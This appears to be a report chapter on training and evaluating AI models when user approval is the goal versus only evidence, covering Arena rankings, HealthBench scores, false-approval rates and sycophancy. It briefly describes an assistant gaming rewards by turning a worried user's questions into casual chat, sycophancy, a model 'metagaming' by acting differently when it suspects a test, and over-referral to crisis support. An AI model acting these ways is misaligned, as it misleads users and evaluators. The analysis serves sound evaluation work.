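The company also has to decide which reward applies, and it will sometimes be wrong. One precaution is to check the facts in every answer, whatever the request looks like. A limerick about a cat has almost no facts to get wrong, so checking it takes little work. The check must take the user's aim into account, or it will count talking hedgehogs as errors and penalise the plausible wrong answer that the pharmacy lecturer asked for.

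Classification can also give the assistant a bad incentive. If training rewards flattery more in casual chats than in medical consultations, the assistant may learn to turn a worried user's questions into casual chat. The company can reduce this risk by classifying a conversation from the user's messages and ignoring the assistant's attempts to change the subject.

Users often switch from one kind of task to the other during a conversation. The widowed bus driver might talk about football for twenty minutes and then mention that he has stopped taking his heart tablets. A single rating for the whole conversation could be high because of the football, even if the assistant answered the news about the tablets with another joke. Each reply therefore needs its own reward, chosen using everything the user has said so far.

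Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases of assistants staying just as enthusiastic after users mentioned distress or lack of sleep. They say current systems have little machinery for deliberately adjusting their tone. Developers could train on conversations that switch partway through and reward the assistant for noticing, but they would also need to reward it for not overreacting. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering the question.

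### Separate modes or separate models

Modes are the easiest way to separate the two kinds of behaviour, because a developer can create them with instructions alone. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply lowered its score on general-knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided that loss. But the results varied between models, and none of the instructions reduced sycophancy much.

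Users could also choose a mode, as in the well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose. That choice shows how much someone wants the assistant to challenge them, but not whether their approval is the goal of a given task. Whether they chose a blunt coach or an obliging concierge, they may ask for a silly limerick, which succeeds if they like it, or ask about warfarin, where they could approve of a wrong answer.

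Separate models would give stronger protection, since training one model on enjoyment can't change another that answers medical questions. They would be most useful for products with a narrow purpose, such as a storytelling app. In a general assistant, the system would have to send each message to the right model, and the headache question needs both medical accuracy and a good manner in the same reply.

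A storytelling model would still need some medical knowledge, because a user might interrupt a story to ask about a chest pain. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that specialised training could leave a small model less accurate than it was before that training. For a general assistant, it is therefore probably better to train one capable model with both rewards and have a separate checker review any reply that could affect someone's health, money or legal position. The checker shouldn't train on user approval, so that it doesn't learn to pass answers because people like them.

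## How evaluations should differ between the two kinds of task

Even after training an assistant carefully, a company still has to test whether it tells good stories and gives safe advice about warfarin. The best-known public tests are preference leaderboards, which rank models by people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one or calls a tie. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena as the most influential preference leaderboard.

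### How votes become a ranking

Arena gives each model a single score by fitting the votes to the equation that reward models use for answers. The gap between two models' scores gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that Arena uses this method instead of the Elo ratings used in chess because Elo ratings depend heavily on the order of the contests. Leaderboards vary in how they handle ties. For example, *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, counts half of the tied votes as wins for each side.

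Under this equation, odds multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A should beat C by six to one, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Arena can therefore rank models that are rarely compared directly. It publishes the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

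People often prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena also offers "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the equation. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a score gap of about 0.41, and A's extra length accounts for an estimated 0.25 of that gap, based on all the votes. The remaining gap of 0.16 means A would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

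Whether style control, which adjusts ratings for features such as length, makes sense depends on the task. A family may enjoy a bedtime story more because it is longer, and style control would then subtract part of the story's success. A contract review shouldn't get credit for padding, but a longer review may also cover more of the contract, and the adjustment doesn't separate padding from added coverage. It also doesn't remove the effects of flattery and a confident tone unless someone measures those too.

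### Faults in the rankings

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether one score per model can predict how people vote between closely related models. People compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. The economist Gérard Debreu described this problem in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music.

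In 1.8 million Arena votes, the stronger of two versions of the same language model beat the other by more, on average, than their scores predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 contests with the smaller Llama 3 8B that didn't end in a tie, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For pairs like this, the real gap was on average 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, enough to turn a predicted 70% into 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a company deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one, because the company needs accurate odds between those two versions.

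Bakshi and colleagues cite two other critiques. In 2025, Singh and colleagues documented private testing on Arena and uneven sampling of models. Private testing is a problem if a company publishes only its best result. If ten equally good versions have scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 15 points better than it is. In 2026, Haghtalab and colleagues showed that combining votes into one score sacrifices a kind of stability because voters differ.

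Better statistics could reduce these faults, but even a perfect count of votes would show only which answers voters preferred. That directly measures success when voters ask for jokes for their own amusement. It is only indirect evidence that a lease summary is accurate, and nobody can tell how good that evidence is without asking a lawyer. Even for stories, Arena records its visitors' first reactions, while a parent wants to know what their own child will enjoy for weeks.

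### Testing whether people enjoy something

When user approval is the goal itself, the product's intended users should judge it. To compare two storytelling models, a company could recruit 200 families and give each family stories from both, in random order and without naming the models. Reading whole stories on different evenings is closer to ordinary use than comparing two opening paragraphs on a screen.

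The test should last for several weeks, because novelty fades, as it did with the warm companions in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

A company that provides evening stories for families should ask them, a week after the last story, whether they are glad they spent their evenings that way, and report how many didn't reply. If 100 families start, 60 reply and 54 of those are glad, the company could advertise 90% satisfaction even though the share of all 100 who are glad could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The 40 who didn't reply may have left because they were bored.

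The company can also check whether users still approve after learning how the system works. Before asking the final questions, it could tell a random half of a detective serial's readers that training rewarded chapters that made people open the next one. It could tell a random half of an AI companion's users that training produced its affectionate manner and that its maker earns more from longer conversations. If the informed users approve much less than the others, some of the others' approval depends on not knowing these facts.

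The company should still interpret a drop by asking whether the new information changes how people feel about the time they spent or only how they feel about the company. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research rated identical replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, and someone may dislike a company's methods but still be glad to have read the serial.

### Testing against an independent standard

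When approval is only evidence of success, evaluators should first decide what would count as success regardless of approval. For a bug fix, they can check whether the program produces the right output. In medicine, waiting for outcomes can be slow and dangerous, so experts often judge the answers instead.

HealthBench, the medical test that Gunjal and colleagues used for their rubric-trained models, is a prominent example. OpenAI released it in 2025, and *Introducing HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. A language model checks each reply against the physicians' rubric, and the reply's score is the share of available points it earns, as *TheraAgent* (2026) explains.

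The first version of HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as the grader. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, but that may not be very often. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a separate test of emergency medicine in which physicians gave exactly the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. The same paper describes HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to 34 important criteria that several doctors had validated.

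A successor, HealthBench Professional, is now common in comparisons of leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, gave these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, since a long reply can score higher just by mentioning more things. It tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 was blocked from answering, OpenAI used Opus 5's answer instead, which may have affected Fable 5.1's score.

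These details matter because the gaps are small. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists a self-reported score of 66.0% for Claude Fable 5. That is about five points higher than OpenAI's figure for the same model, and also higher than OpenAI's figure for Astra. Different settings, such as the length adjustment, might explain the difference. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September because of a misconfiguration, so the launch figure for Astra may be wrong.

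Rubrics can miss errors that their writers didn't anticipate. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) identifies hallucinations, false details that models make up, as a blind spot in medical evaluation. HealthBench also covers communication, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. But a patient's ability to act on a reply is better evidence that it is clear than a doctor's opinion. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that much of a model's knowledge can fail to inform a user's decision.

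Evaluators should therefore show the same answers to the intended users and record whether they approve of each one, alongside the expert's verdict. They can then report the false-approval rate, the share of failed answers that users approved of. Neither leaderboards nor rubric scores are enough to calculate this rate, because leaderboards don't record failures and rubric scores don't record approval.

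### A scorecard for two models

Suppose a company is choosing between two models, Wren and Heron. Each reviews 200 contracts for small businesses, and a review succeeds if it finds every serious problem that a panel of lawyers found. Each model also tells stories to families for a month.

| | Wren | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Contract reviews that succeeded | 60% | 85% |
| Contract reviews that users approved of | 93% | 74% |
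| False-approval rate for contract reviews | 90% | 40% |
| Stories that families approved of on the night | 90% | 70% |
| Families glad of the stories a week after the month ended, knowing how the model works | 84% | 66% |

Wren missed a serious problem in 80 contracts, and users approved of 72 of those reviews. Heron missed a serious problem in 30 contracts, and users approved of 12 of those reviews. If 1,000 bakeries relied on Wren, about 360 would approve of a review that missed a serious problem, compared with 60 for Heron. A company that looked only at average approval, which is 91.5% for Wren and 72% for Heron, would choose Wren for everything.

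Averaging the success rates instead would put Heron slightly ahead, at 75.5% to Wren's 72%. That is little help to a parent, whose child would probably prefer Wren's stories. The order also depends on how much weight each task gets. Wren leads if stories count for more than about 58% of the total, so the company could choose weights that make either model win.

The company could use Heron for contracts and Wren for stories. If it can offer only one model, it should first decide how many missed contract problems it will accept, because better stories don't fix an unenforceable clause.

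### Sycophancy with and without facts

A scorecard could also include sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o measured it. But researchers use the word for quite different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by what the assistant was responding to and whether it did so openly. The table shows how many papers covered each kind; some covered several.

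| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | The user's traits | The user's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as open agreement or praise | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit, such as selective framing or omission | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The most studied behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, which is also the easiest to test because the researcher knows the answer. An assistant that passes such tests may still accept a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of factual pushback, but the least on ELEPHANT, which covers validation and framing in personal advice. The two benchmarks may also have tested different versions of Gemini, but a single sycophancy score would hide the difference between the behaviours.

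Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. But the researchers often disagreed about which of 24 behaviours counted as sycophantic. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21. They rated giving way on opinions and giving way on facts as about equally sycophantic.

"Giving way" is harder to define when there is no fact to defend. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues (2025) to count an assistant as sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's position than a rational agent would on the same evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that wedding guests will find a joke offensive, and the groom says they won't. If grooms say this of 80% of harmless jokes and 40% of offensive ones, the assistant should lower its estimate to about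 54%, and lowering it to 20% would be sycophantic.

This works because the guests will either be offended or not. If the groom wants the joke only for his own amusement, his saying it is funny is nearly conclusive, and an assistant that fully accepts his verdict makes no mistake. With moral and artistic opinions, people don't agree on how much a user's view should count as evidence, so it is unclear what a rational agent would do.

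Evaluators can still test for consistency even if no fact settles how good a poem is. They could show an assistant the same poem twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who hates it. If the assistant tells one user that the poem is moving and the other that it is sentimental rubbish, its assessment is inconsistent. But if both users had asked for a new poem to suit their tastes, writing them different poems would be good service.

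Where approval is the goal itself, pleasing the user can't itself be sycophantic. The assistant can still be sycophantic if it presents praise as its own assessment or leaves out alternatives the user would have wanted to consider. A limerick that calls the user's cat the wisest animal in Europe does neither. One check is to tell users that the assistant praised the opposite opinion just as warmly, and see whether they still value the praise.

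A California bill, SB 1119, defines sycophancy by its effects, calling behaviour "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Evaluators can apply this definition without an independent fact to check the response against, but Ye and colleagues object that it doesn't say which behaviours have that effect. They cite an experiment in which validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation more, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. Evaluators should measure validation and one-sided facts separately.

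Most sycophancy tests use single replies or very short conversations. Ye and colleagues report Anthropic data in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback.

### Whether the model knows which task it has

An assistant could do well on separate tests of stories and drug questions but fail when it isn't told which kind of task it has been given. Evaluators can test this with pairs of requests that share a topic but have different aims. For example, a parent asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and a pharmacy lecturer asks for a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In another pair, one user wants a flattering interviewer for fun, and the other is preparing for a real interview. In some tests, the kind of task should change partway through the conversation, as when a bus driver stops talking about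 football and mentions his heart tablets.

The evaluator should judge what the assistant does, since an assistant might describe the task correctly and still give the wrong kind of answer. The evaluation should report how often the assistant treats a matter of fact as one of taste, and how often it does the reverse. An assistant that fact-checks everything would never make the first mistake, which is the more dangerous one, but it would spoil a story about a talking hedgehog by explaining that hedgehogs can't talk.

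When the user's aim is unclear, evaluators should count asking about it as a good response if the answer matters. OpenAI says Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. An evaluator could test this by requesting a horoscope twice, once with a hint that the user may postpone an operation because of it and once without.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for Astra discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. An assistant that does this might correct mistakes in what looks like a medical benchmark but still reassure the parent in an ordinary chat. Test conversations should therefore resemble real ones, including typing errors and changes of subject.

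### The cost of finding failures

Expert review costs much more than collecting user votes. If a lawyer takes half an hour to check a contract review and charges $200 an hour, checking 10,000 reviews would cost $1 million. To save money, a company might check only those that users complain about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two of its models, lists performance in cases flagged by users among its evaluations, alongside HealthBench and the newer MentalHealthBench. Flagged cases are useful, but they can only contain failures that a user suspected.

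A company can get a much better estimate by also checking a random sample of the answers users liked. Suppose users approve of 9,000 of the 10,000 contract reviews. Lawyers check 300 of the approved reviews and find that 20% failed, then check 100 of the remaining reviews and find that 50% failed. The company can estimate 1,800 failures among the approved reviews and 500 among the rest, a false-approval rate of 78%. The 400 checks would cost $40,000. Checking only the reviews without approval would have missed most of the failures.

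As models improve, failures become rarer, which makes the false-approval rate harder to measure. Heron's 40% comes from only 30 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. For a model that fails 2% of the time, lawyers would have to check about 5,000 reviews to find 100 failures. Researchers could instead plant faults in some reviews and see who notices, as long as they tell participants afterwards. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

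Language models can do some of the judging more cheaply, but their judgments don't always match people's preferences. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* compared a model judge's rankings with Arena's human ranking, using each of a dozen models in turn as the fixed point of comparison. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. At 0.5, the two rankings put about three-quarters of pairs of models in the same order. A company can use a model judge to discard obviously weak stories, but it should still ask families to choose between the good ones.

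### Who chooses the measure

Whoever chooses the measure influences which model wins. OpenAI created HealthBench, runs it on competitors' models and publishes a table with its own model at the top. The results may be sound, but outsiders would have more reason to trust them if an independent group chose the questions and the grader. Companies should also name their measures before they see the results. Otherwise each can truthfully advertise the measure that favors its model, as when Wren's maker advertises approval and Heron's maker advertises accuracy.

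Users of the service should help decide which results count, and experts should judge whether an answer achieved them. A lawyer can say whether a late-payment clause would hold up in court, but a bakery owner may care more about keeping a café as a customer and might prefer a gentler clause that recovers less money. Students might want to pass an exam while their teachers want them to understand the subject, so an evaluation of tutoring could report both results, and each school could decide which matters more.
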